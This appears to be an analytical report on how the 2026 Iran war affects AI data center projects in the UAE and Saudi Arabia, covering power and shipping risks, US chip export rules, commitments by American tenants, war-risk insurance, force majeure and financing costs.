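Iran has attacked refineries in the Gulf, and the war disrupted Saudi Arabia's petrochemical complex at Jubail. Amazon has blamed its March outages on damage and firefighting at its own buildings, not on the national grid. Masdar has kept its 2027 date, which suggests that its solar site had suffered no serious damage by July.

The greater fear is an attack on infrastructure that many customers share. Gas supplies 71% of the UAE's electricity, so damage to the Dolphin pipeline or a large gas processing plant could affect several power stations at once. The Barakah nuclear plant generates about a fifth of the country's electricity at a single site. Some Gulf plants produce fresh water as well as electricity, so one strike could cut off both. In a serious shortage, the government would presumably supply homes and hospitals before AI developers.

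Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* argues that renewable energy is much less exposed to conflict than gas. A missile that hit Masdar's 90 square kilometers of solar panels would destroy only a small part of them, and the panels don't depend on a gas pipeline. But the plant's batteries and substations are more concentrated, and without them the campus could lose its supply even if nearly all the panels survived.

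### Shipping, cables and fuel prices

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened the supply of imported equipment for data centers under construction. Aircraft can deliver chips, which are light for their value, but turbines and large transformers can weigh hundreds of tons and normally travel by sea. David Bellman of the data company SynMax argues in EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* that data centers "don't depend on global shipping", but this is true only of finished ones, which send their product through cables.

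Ships can unload at Fujairah or Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast, and trucks can take most cargo from there to Abu Dhabi. This route avoids the Strait of Hormuz, but ships using it can still be attacked, as a tanker was off Khor Fakkan in December. Khazna finished its first two buildings despite the strait's closure, but the later gigawatts are more exposed because most of their equipment has yet to arrive.

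The war has also made some computing equipment more expensive. The disruption at Jubail reduced the supply of a resin used in circuit boards, and EnterpriseAM reports that input costs rose by as much as 40% in parts of the circuit board industry. Builders outside the Gulf, such as those in Virginia, also need circuit boards, so this raises the cost of AI data centers generally and puts the Gulf at little disadvantage.

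Damage to the undersea cables through the strait is feared but does not appear to have happened so far. The known disruption to traffic came from the attacks on the data centers. A cable cut would most affect a site that answers requests from users abroad. A training run could continue without an outside connection if its data and chips were all on the same campus. The UAE has other cable landings at Fujairah, outside the strait, and networks can send traffic overland through Saudi Arabia, although having fewer routes would reduce capacity and lengthen delays.

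Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, rose from about $72 a barrel to a peak of nearly $120, according to The Next Web. It also reports that "gas prices" for UAE consumers jumped 30% in April, but this probably refers to motor fuel, whose price the government adjusts monthly. The increase is therefore weak evidence that power for data centers became more expensive. Climatescope gives the same average electricity price for 2019 and 2024, although world gas prices soared between those years, which suggests that the government largely shields customers from the market.

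Bellman goes further and argues that the war makes power cheaper inside the Gulf, because energy that producers can't export stays at home. This is partly plausible, since the UAE's existing LNG export plant on Das Island can ship about as much gas in a year as the full campus would burn. But much of ADNOC's gas comes out of the ground together with oil, so a blockade that forced the company to pump less oil would also reduce its gas supply. Fuel that is cheap only because exports have stopped is also a poor basis for a data center that should run for decades.

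### Saudi Arabia's version of the offer

Saudi Arabia has more land than the UAE, a larger power system and enough gas of its own not to need a pipeline from a neighbor. Humain's planned 6 GW would use at least 52.6 TWh a year. The kingdom generates more than 400 TWh, so the plan would add at most about 13% to that, a smaller proportional increase than the Abu Dhabi campus would require in the UAE.

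Saudi Arabia still burns a lot of oil to make electricity, which is a weakness in its offer. Running 1 GW of computers on oil for a year would take nearly 15 million barrels, or about 40,000 a day. At the pre-war price of $72 a barrel, the oil alone would be worth about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly twice what industrial customers pay for electricity. At $100 it would be worth 17 cents. The kingdom could probably sell the oil it burns for data centers, because it can pipe crude across the country and export it from the Red Sea. Bellman's point about trapped fuel therefore applies less there.

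The Saudi government is trying to fix this. The IEA reports that the kingdom's power plants continued to switch from oil to gas in 2025. The kingdom is also adding solar plants and aims to have about 48 gigawatt-hours of battery storage by 2030, according to Chambers. It invited bids for another 12 gigawatt-hours in April 2026, during the war. These batteries can run at full power for four hours, which is long enough to store some solar power for the evening but not to supply a data center all night. Gas plants would still have to provide most of the overnight power.

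Saudi Arabia's other advantage is its Red Sea coast. Ships can reach the Oxagon site without passing through Hormuz, and operators there can use seawater for cooling. Oxagon is also more than 1,000 km from Iran, beyond the reach of the short-range weapons that threaten Abu Dhabi. Iran's ballistic missiles can still reach it, since Iran has fired them at nearby Jordan. The Red Sea has its own dangers. Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, attacked ships there after 2023, and damage to cables near Jeddah slowed internet traffic in September 2025.

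Most of Humain's planned capacity would be away from that coast. Its 6 GW campus at Al-Saad is inland, east of Riyadh. The area gets much of its water through long pipelines from desalination plants on the Persian Gulf. Dry cooling would reduce that dependence but use more electricity. The state loan in November for grid connections serving up to 1 GW helps, but later capacity at Al-Saad will also need more power stations and lines.

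### What is left of the offer

The Gulf still has abundant sunshine, gas reserves and empty land, and its governments can still approve a power plant faster than most Western ones. The case for building outside the United States may even have grown stronger as more Americans oppose data centers near their homes. But because of the war, developers can no longer assume that equipment will arrive on time or that a large site near cheap power is safe.

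Mayank Maheshwari of Morgan Stanley told Tom's Hardware that hyperscalers could divert projects from the Gulf to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia, while Mark Whyte of the consulting firm Control Risks saw "no slowdown in activity". Maheshwari's concern applies mainly to capacity developers have not yet committed to, including most of the 5 GW in Abu Dhabi and of Humain's 6 GW.

The Gulf can still offer much cheaper power than Britain and probably a shorter wait for it than northern Virginia. But even before the war, it offered only a small advantage to an American developer with its own gas turbines and a willing local government. Protecting a site could now cost as much as several years of savings on electricity, so energy alone is no longer a strong reason for that developer to choose the Gulf.

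## Chips and customers from the United States

The Gulf states can fund and power data centers, but the chips and most of the large customers still have to come from the United States. Nvidia needs US government permission to ship its best chips to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and the companies that rent computing by the hundred megawatts are mostly American. Winston Ma, who warned about "high-tech real estate with empty servers," told Fattah and colleagues that the projects needed both "clear US regulatory alignment" and long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers.

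A data center owner without a tenant will usually not buy chips, so a finished building with power and cooling but almost no computers inside is a more likely failure than idle computers. Khazna's two new buildings in Abu Dhabi fit that description in November, although that is normal for a site at the start of commissioning.

### How export licensing works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. Normally the exporter applies for a licence and identifies the goods, who will receive them and who will use them. Officials consider whether the chips could end up with a banned buyer, and can require security measures and regular reports. A licence covers a set quantity, so a growing data center needs new licences.

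American exporters have needed licenses to send advanced chips to parts of the Middle East since October 2023, ThePrint reports. Washington feared that China would use the region to get chips it could not buy directly, and worried particularly about G42, which had long-standing ties to China. In 2024 BIS let foreign data centers apply to become "validated end users", which could receive chips under a general authorization.

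In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump toured the Gulf that same month, and the deals made there partly took the rule's place.

### The 2025 bargain

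Under the deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers. According to the White House's summary at the time, the UAE made a broader commitment to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. Read literally, this would require the UAE to match a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi by supporting another 5 GW in the United States. At $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, those sites would cost $150 billion to $190 billion, though other investors could pay part of that. The deal therefore also helps fund data centers in the United States, the main alternative to building in the Gulf.

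G42's deal to cut AI ties with China left other ties in place. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* notes that Mubadala, which backs G42, takes part in a joint UAE-China investment fund. June Park of Singapore Management University called this a hedging strategy common among American allies. Taking part in the fund does not necessarily break the deal, which concerned AI, but it gives critics in Washington a reason to doubt G42.

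The first large approvals came six months after the deal. According to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026), the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025 to receive Nvidia's GB300 chips, apparently up to 35,000 each. Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia puts about 27,000 chips in 84 MW. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need roughly 110 MW, and G42's allowance would fill about one of the two buildings that Khazna has finished.

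### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, two days after Trump declared the ceasefire over, BIS stopped requiring case-by-case approval for some buyers in the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists among the reasons for the rule the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran. The war therefore seems to have made the chips easier to get, although it also made the Abu Dhabi campus more dangerous.

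Under the rule, advanced chips can go to the UAE without a licence if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers can receive. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, and another firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), calls the change "not a wholesale decontrol". Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Khazna is not on the list, but that matters little if Khazna supplies the buildings and someone else owns and uses the chips.

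The investment fund MGX is not on the list either, but BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving it, which caused a political row. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule. BIS issued the rule without a vote in Congress, and a later administration could withdraw it the same way.

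The most important limit is that the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. By then the two companies must become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define, or apply again. Days after the rule appeared, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. Selling a minority stake may not be enough to qualify, since Sheikh Tahnoun would still control the company.

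G42 could receive chips for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE before April, but not for the other 800 MW, because the buildings for that capacity are unlikely to be ready before mid-2028.

The approvals for the eight American companies have no expiry date. If OpenAI or Oracle received the chips and was their only user, and G42 provided only the building, deliveries could continue even if G42's approval lapsed. So American tenants would bring G42 a more secure supply of chips as well as rent.

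### Chinese customers and the November rule

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting computing from a data center in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that officials well above the agency took an interest in it.

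According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, which puts the limit at about 760 H100s. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, so the operator could rent only 0.3% of the computing to such customers without triggering the rule.

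Companies on the July list are not exempt, because that rule left restrictions on particular uses and users in force. Spreading the campus around the UAE would not avoid the limit either, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share work as a single system, as a network of sites probably would. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

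Large Chinese technology companies are among the few non-American customers that could use hundreds of megawatts of data center capacity. The rule makes it much harder to serve them, which leaves the Gulf more dependent on American tenants.

The rules could tighten further. Hancock reports that Jensen Huang's downfall at Nvidia in November gave lawmakers new arguments for adding several chip-control bills to the annual defense act. *Jensen Huang tells US Senate 'computers were smuggled' to China* (Combs, 3 December 2026) reports that Huang had retreated from earlier denials that Nvidia's products had been diverted to China. New controls could slow the Gulf's projects even without targeting the region, since stricter checks on end users would probably apply to G42 and Humain too.

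The US government can also restrict access to AI models. Alhurra reports that a US export control directive on 12 June forced Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two new models. Anthropic had fixed the flaw that prompted the order by 1 July. A data center in Abu Dhabi that ran only American models could lose its main product in the same way, even if it kept all its chips.

### Humain's position

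The July rule applies only to the UAE. Saudi Arabia remains in a country group for which BIS requires licences, so Humain still needs approval for its shipments. Alhurra reports that Humain's November 2025 authorization came with strict security and reporting conditions.

On the day of that authorization, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. At the ratio of power to chips in its October plan, these would need almost 1.9 GW, which matches the capacity Humain was then aiming for by 2030. The US government has therefore authorized about 6% of the chips for that target and has yet to decide on the rest.

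For now, though, licences are probably not limiting Humain. Its October plan calls for 27,000 chips, fewer than the 35,000 already authorized, although the plan switches in 2027 to a newer type, Vera Rubin, which may need separate approval. The state loan that Nexithon Technologies describes pays for about 25 MW of chips, or roughly 8,000, and Humain's cloud service had only 1.1 MW running in September. Unless Humain has bought many more chips without announcing it, it has permission to import far more than it has financing or customers for.

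Humain's plan has always depended on outside customers. Fortune (2025) described its main role as building data centers to lease to hyperscalers and AI companies. Saudi Arabia believed it could serve AI software for 30% less than in the United States. Such a large saving is hard to explain, because most of the cost is chips, which American competitors can buy from the same supplier.

### What the American companies have committed

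An American company can respond to the war by staying, expanding or hedging. It stays if it keeps its prewar agreements, expands if it signs for more capacity or spends more than it had promised, and hedges if it keeps some operations in the Gulf but puts the capacity it cannot do without elsewhere. A signed lease that specifies a size and a minimum payment is much better evidence of any of these than an executive's statement, because the company would lose money by leaving.

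Most of the public evidence consists of statements. In June, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a forum expected major companies not to "walk away" from the Gulf. That expectation has been right so far, since none of the companies has announced a full withdrawal, but a company can stay for years while spending little.

OpenAI and Oracle have the largest role at the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 says it is building the first gigawatt for them to operate (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). Neither company has published a lease, so it is unclear how much of the gigawatt each must pay for or what leaving would cost.

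Fattah and colleagues report that OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites. OpenAI may value Abu Dhabi more than the sites it gave up, but it has also shown that it will abandon foreign projects. The campus has apparently dropped the Stargate name, but this is weak evidence of the war's effects because OpenAI has also dropped the name from newer projects. OpenAI told Reuters of "good progress" on both "infrastructure and adoption priorities", so some of that progress may be in getting people in the UAE to use its products.

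Oracle did not respond to Reuters. Its chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models, but that statement does not commit Oracle to paying for the site. Before the war, Oracle also planned to invest more than $1.5 billion in Saudi Arabia, according to DIGITIMES.

Microsoft has the clearest record of spending. It announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024. In November 2025 it put its total UAE spending from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including $7.9 billion from 2026 onward. Khazna's 200 MW expansion for Microsoft was part of those plans.

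In September 2026, during the war, Microsoft said it would invest more than $10 billion in the region, according to Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026). TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) reports that the sum includes operating costs and covers Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE through 2030. If it also includes the $7.9 billion already promised to the UAE, only a little over $2 billion is new. Even if Microsoft spent $10 billion entirely on AI data centers, including chips, it would get only about 260 to 330 MW of capacity.

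The Saudi cloud region that Microsoft promised for November is a simpler test, because customers can see whether it is open. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that it would have three data centers with independent infrastructure. *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية* (2026), a status check by the software company iFynx, still listed the region as "coming soon" on 28 November. Microsoft probably missed its date, since there is no public confirmation that the region launched in the last two days of the month. A delay of a few weeks would matter little, because Microsoft has already paid for most of what it needs to open.

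Microsoft also announced a partnership with Humain in August. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, Microsoft will provide services to Humain and offer Humain's Arabic language model, ALLaM, on Microsoft's platforms. This makes Humain a Microsoft customer but does not commit Microsoft to renting Humain's data centers.

Amazon is still adding capacity in the Gulf despite the damage to its data centers. It plans to add up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia's AI Zone by 2028, though it could build much less, and iFynx gives December 2026 as the date for Amazon's first Saudi cloud region. Before the war, Amazon had already planned to invest $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia, so the new region does not show that the war pushed it there from the UAE and Bahrain. Meanwhile, Amazon has told customers of its damaged regions to move their work to other continents, the clearest example of the hedging that Ma predicted.

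In November 2025 Musk announced a 500 MW xAI data center with Humain, Hancock reports. It would be by far the largest known American project in Saudi Arabia and would need roughly 160,000 chips, more than four times Humain's authorization. The project does not yet have a site, a contractor or a licence, and xAI does not appear in public reports about the Saudi sites now under construction.

Nvidia and Cisco sell equipment to the projects, so their optimism is less informative than a tenant's would be. In The National's October article *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026), Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's plans had not changed. In May, another Nvidia executive, Marc Domenech, told The National (2026) that the war had made "sovereign AI", meaning systems a country controls itself, seem more urgent. Both may be right about orders, but Nvidia can sell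 a chip and leave the buyer with the risk that a missile destroys it or nobody rents it.

Nvidia's October agreement with Humain is better evidence than either statement because it specifies how many chips are involved and a starting date, but EconoTimes notes that the announcement included no contract value. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that after Huang's departure, Nvidia would probably honor its Gulf contracts but check end users more carefully and announce fewer new deals. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, did not respond to Reuters' questions about the revised campus.

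The table gives the best reading of each company's position in early December 2026 and the evidence that would change it.

| Company | Best reading | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staying | A lease on part of the other 4 GW would show expansion. Leaving its share of the first 200 MW to others would suggest withdrawal |
| Oracle | Staying, on little evidence | Oracle installing its own chips at the campus would confirm its commitment |
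| Microsoft | Staying, perhaps expanding modestly | A breakdown of the $10 billion by country and year would show how much is new |
| Amazon | Hedging | A full restoration of the UAE region would show renewed commitment there. Closing it would show a retreat |
| xAI | Announced only | A named site and an export licence would make the project credible |
| Nvidia | Still selling | Large deliveries in 2027 would show that its customers have the money and the permission |

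### Whether the buildings will have tenants

Khazna says the war has caused no slowdown in "customer demand or confidence," but this may be weak evidence of new demand. Its best-known customers, Microsoft and the operators of Stargate UAE, made their plans before the war. If none of them has cancelled, Khazna's claim could be true even if it has signed no new tenants.

The claim is most believable for the first gigawatt, which has two American operators with permission to import chips. It is much less believable for the other four gigawatts. None of the hyperscalers that G42 was talking to in 2025 has publicly signed for any of that capacity. Apple, Google and Meta could all send chips to the UAE without a licence, but none has announced that it will take space on the campus. The war may have discouraged them, or they may be waiting to learn where the buildings will be.

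G42 has offered little evidence of foreign demand. In October its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes points out that G42's announcement named no overseas customers and did not forecast export revenue.

The UAE government could rent some of the space. In April it set a goal of using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. But the country's data centers used a combined average of about 340 MW in 2025. Domestic use would have to grow greatly to fill even the first gigawatt, so most of a 5 GW campus would need foreign customers.

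Saudi Arabia has several possible tenants, but most would take little capacity. Amazon, Nebius and the unnamed American customer in Humain's October plan would take up to 50 MW each. Together that is at most 150 MW, or 2.5% of Humain's 6 GW, and less if the unnamed customer is Amazon. Adding xAI's 500 MW would raise the share to about 11%, but most of that would depend on one unconfirmed project.

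The best argument against Ma is that the world is short of computing. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank, told Alhurra in July that demand for AI data centers was rising sharply worldwide. A finished data center with power and permission to import chips would probably find a tenant, perhaps at a lower rent because of the risk of attack. Khazna's first 200 MW is therefore unlikely to stay empty for long.

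A worldwide shortage helps planned data centers less than existing ones, because hyperscalers can respond by building somewhere safer. Humain is already buying chips in small batches and looking for customers before it builds most of its capacity. Without tenants, most of the planned data centers will probably never be built.

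## What the war costs investors

Anyone who finances a data center in the Gulf now faces four kinds of cost from the war. A strike can destroy buildings and chips, and it can interrupt service to paying customers, sometimes without doing much damage. Construction also becomes more expensive, even at sites that Iran has never attacked. Capital becomes more expensive too, because investors want a higher return for the added risk.

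Contracts, insurance and state ownership can move these costs from one party to another:

| Cost | Who pays at first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Physical loss | Whoever owns the building or the chips | An insurer, up to the policy's limit, or the state if it owns the company |
| Interrupted service | The operator, through refunds and lost fees, and its customers | The lender, if the owner can no longer repay its loan |
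| More expensive construction | The contractor, if it agreed to a fixed price | The owner, if the contractor can claim its extra costs, or the tenant through higher rent |
| Higher required return | The developer, when it borrows or sells shares | The tenant through higher rent, or the state if it provides cheaper money |

### What Amazon has lost

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to shareholders for the first three months of 2026, gives the best figures for an owner's losses. It lists $447 million of "other operating expense", which the company attributes mainly to its damaged Middle East data centers, write-downs of other assets, and the amortization of intangible assets. It does not give the share for each. The same line was $308 million a year earlier, before the war, so the $139 million increase is a rough guess at the damage.

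Amazon can easily afford this, since even the full $447 million is less than its average daily capital spending that quarter. But the report covers only the first month of the war, so it leaves out the later losses in Bahrain.

Amazon also lost revenue. It waived all usage charges in its UAE region for March, a spokesperson told the security publication CSO. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*, citing Forbes, puts the credits to customers at about $150 million. This is probably in addition to the $447 million, since waived charges reduce sales rather than add to expenses. Amazon could keep many of the affected customers by moving them to its data centers on other continents, but a company with sites only in the Gulf would lose those customers too.

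Each investor's loss on the Abu Dhabi campus would depend on what it owned. By the earlier estimates, the first two buildings cost about $2 billion, and the chips and related equipment to fill them would cost about $5.6 billion. If Khazna owns the buildings and an American tenant owns the chips, the tenant could lose nearly three times as much as Khazna.

### War-risk insurance

Ordinary property insurance covers fires and floods but usually excludes war, so an insurer can refuse to pay for a fire started by a drone. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Conflict and geopolitical instability* that owners can buy war cover separately, often from specialist insurers. Moneywise reports that insurance did not cover the damage to Amazon's sites.

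Insurers exclude war because it can damage many of their customers' properties at once. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that insurers had $70 billion to $80 billion of war and political violence cover on land-based property in the Middle East, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East war risk exposure up to $80B* (2026). A premium for this cover has to pay for an insurer's expected losses, its running costs, and the capital it must hold in case a year's losses are much higher than expected.

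Premiums for war and terrorism insurance rose about twentyfold in the first month of the war. At the beginning of April, Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said that $100 million of cover used to cost $250,000 a year (0.25% of the sum insured) and now cost $5 million (5%), according to Hoffman's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (2026). S&P Global Ratings gave a somewhat higher price for Gulf real estate, 6 to 8% of the property's value, up from well below 1% in peacetime, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026).

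Part of a 5% premium pays for insurers' costs and profit, so the rate does not mean that they expected to lose one building in 20 every year. A full payout is also more likely when a policy covers only the first $100 million of a very valuable site, because fairly limited damage would reach that limit.

The limit on war cover is a bigger problem for data centers than its price. Before the war, a developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single property, Peiser said. By April, Aon could "probably" arrange no more than $100 million. The old limit would have covered both of Khazna's finished buildings, though not their chips. The new one would cover about 5% of the buildings' cost, or just over 1% with a full set of chips included. Peiser had little reason to exaggerate how hard cover was to find, since brokers earn money by arranging it.

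Demand for political violence cover jumped just as insurers were trying to reduce their risk. In March, insurers and brokers received hundreds of requests from data centers, ports, hotels and energy projects, mainly in the Gulf (Business Insurance, *Insurers see surge of political violence cover requests*, 2026). Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, responded by raising premiums, tightening terms and offering less cover (Insurance Business, *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market*).

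Both sets of prices date from early April, soon after the heaviest Iranian fire, so later buyers may have paid less. But the truces probably did not bring premiums back to their old level. After the June memorandum, Jack Kennedy of S&P Global still thought renewed escalation was likely and a long-term deal unlikely, and the ceasefire collapsed a few weeks later.

Many owners have yet to pay the new prices. The Oman Observer, citing Moody's, reports that political violence policies usually last a year and that insurers generally can't cancel them early. An owner who bought cover in January 2026 would keep the old price until it had to renew in January 2027. Khazna's two new buildings may need new cover at about the same time, because construction insurance usually ends when a site goes into service.

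### Gaps that have little to do with the war

Large AI campuses would be hard to insure fully even in peacetime. In *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test*, Delpuech (2026) of S&P Global Ratings estimates that a single campus can contain $20 billion to $30 billion of insurable property, compared with typical limits of $5 billion to $10 billion for a bridge or tunnel. Stargate UAE would be worth at least $30 billion. Worldwide, up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*. So the war has made an existing insurance shortage much worse in the Gulf.

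Another gap in insurance for lost income is that it often pays only after physical damage. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, notes that outages rarely meet that condition. A bank that could not process payments because Amazon's servers were down had no damage at its own offices, so it would need a policy that also covers damage to its suppliers. The law firm McGuireWoods expects disputes over which suppliers count and how directly they must serve the policyholder (*When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*).

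A government can cover war losses that private insurers will not. Israel has a state scheme for property losses directly related to the war (Carrier Management, 2026). The United States has announced a $20 billion insurance facility for the Gulf. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) explains that the facility covers eligible ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz and their cargo. It could help a developer import transformers, but it would not pay for a damaged data center.

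The UAE and Saudi governments would bear much of an uninsured loss even without such a scheme, because they back G42 and Humain, respectively. An American company that put its own chips in G42's or Humain's buildings would have that backing only if its contract provided for it.

### An illustration of when protection pays

An owner who cannot buy enough insurance has more reason to pay for protection such as walls and blast panels. The figures in this illustration are hypothetical.

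Suppose a facility costs F to build and protection adds a share h to that cost, so the owner pays hF once. A successful strike would cost the owner L. If protection reduces the chance of such a loss by d each year, it saves an average of dL a year, or dLT over T years. It pays for itself when dLT is greater than hF, which means that:

**d > hF / (LT)**

Let F be $2.4 billion, h 6%, L $3 billion and T 10 years. L is higher than F because a strike would also interrupt business and could destroy equipment that F does not include. Protection then costs $144 million, and the owner breaks even if the protection lowers the yearly chance of such a loss by 0.48 percentage points. A reduction from 2% to 1.5% would be just enough.

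Whether protection is worth its cost depends heavily on how much a strike would cost the owner. If the loss would be only $1 billion, perhaps because the site had few chips, protection would have to lower the yearly chance of a strike by 1.44 percentage points to be worthwhile. An owner might therefore wait to add some protection until the chips were about to arrive, if adding it later did not cost much more.

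The formula assumes that the risk stays the same for ten years, that protection costs nothing to maintain, and that every successful strike does the same damage. It also counts a dollar saved in the tenth year as equal to a dollar spent today. If the owner discounts future savings by 8% a year, the required reduction rises from 0.48 to about 0.72 points. But a $3 billion loss could bankrupt a smaller company, which might reasonably pay more for protection than the formula would justify.

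Insurance prices are a rough guide to whether the reduction is realistic. If the yearly chance of a $3 billion loss were 5%, matching the April premium, protection would have to prevent only about one such loss in ten. Before the war, when cover cost 0.25%, protection would probably not have paid for itself, because even eliminating the risk would have lowered the yearly chance of a loss by less than 0.48 points.

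Protection also looks cheap compared with insurance. At 6% of the property's value, one year of war cover for this facility would cost $144 million, as much as protection that lasts ten years. But insurance would also pay for a direct hit from a heavy missile, up to the policy's limit.

### Construction costs and force majeure

Reliable figures for how much the war has raised Gulf construction prices are scarce. EnterpriseAM reported in May that the price of copper foil, a material in circuit boards, had risen by about 30%, but buyers everywhere pay the higher price. Gulf builders also face longer delivery routes, more expensive shipping insurance, and extra security for their workers. If these expenses added 10% to the Saudi construction price of $10 million per megawatt, a gigawatt of data centers would cost another $1 billion, excluding chips.

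A contractor who agreed to a fixed price normally has to absorb such increases. But most large contracts include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of an event beyond its control. Qatar invoked force majeure on its gas deliveries in March, according to Infralogic's *Iran war forces Gulf infra investors to tackle new risks*.

Many construction contracts in the region use standard terms from FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers. The two common versions both list war and hostilities among the events that can entitle a contractor to relief, according to *Construction amid war and hostilities* by the law firm Fenwick Elliott. The contractor can claim extra time and the extra costs that war causes, so much of the bill passes to the owner. Either side can end the contract if the event stops substantially all the work for 84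 days in a row, or for more than 140 days in total. In a war that keeps pausing, shorter stoppages could add up to more than 140 days.

Higher costs alone do not usually count as force majeure in the UAE, where the law distinguishes between hardship and impossibility. In 2024, Dubai's highest court confirmed that war qualifies only if it directly prevents a party from carrying out the contract, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran conflict triggers force majeure wave across GCC*. A contractor whose transformers cannot reach the site may have a good claim, but the claim is weaker if they could still be trucked from Fujairah at a higher price. Saudi law and the UAE's new civil code, in force since June 2026, both allow the contract to end if the work becomes impossible, according to infra.global's *Force majeure in the firing line*.

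Some suppliers seem to have used the war as an excuse. MEED's *Force majeure will not cure pre-existing construction industry breaches* (April 2026) described Gulf contractors as "inundated" with force majeure notices, including from suppliers who wanted to keep large advance payments. It cited a Dubai ruling that contractors could use against opportunistic claims. Suppliers could not blame the war for breaches they had committed before it began, which matters for projects that were already late in February, such as Khazna's site in Ajman.

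In *Force Majeure!* (2026), the law firm Bracewell warned developers to check their notice deadlines because they could lose their protection by missing one. However, a consultant told Infralogic in March that government agencies that had commissioned projects were willing to accept limited delays without a formal claim. A builder working for a state company may therefore get more time than its contract allows.

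By September the argument was about new contracts. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reported that the war had not stopped investment in data centers but that negotiators were examining force majeure clauses much more closely. One likely reason is that FIDIC's terms give relief only for events that a party could not reasonably have provided against before signing, and anyone who signed in September 2026 knew that Iran was attacking data centers.

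New contracts therefore need to specify which kinds of attack they cover and who pays for each. In a data center lease, the developer wants to avoid penalties if the war delays construction, and the tenant wants to stop paying rent if an attack shuts the building down. The lender wants the rent to continue because the developer needs it to repay the loan. If the lease lets the tenant stop paying, the developer may have to borrow less or find a guarantor, which in the Gulf would often be the state.

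### The return investors require

Investors who accept the risk will normally ask for a higher return. For a gigawatt of data center capacity costing $30 billion, each additional percentage point adds $300 million a year. That is more than the $260 million a year that a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi might save on electricity compared with the United States.

Gaps in insurance could raise the return that a project has to earn. Delpuech expects that these gaps could limit how lenders finance large data centers, and that lenders may favor sites whose owners can credibly restore them after damage. A developer that can borrow less has to put in more of its own money, and shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do. G42 and Humain can handle this better than a private developer because their state owners can accept a low return if they choose.

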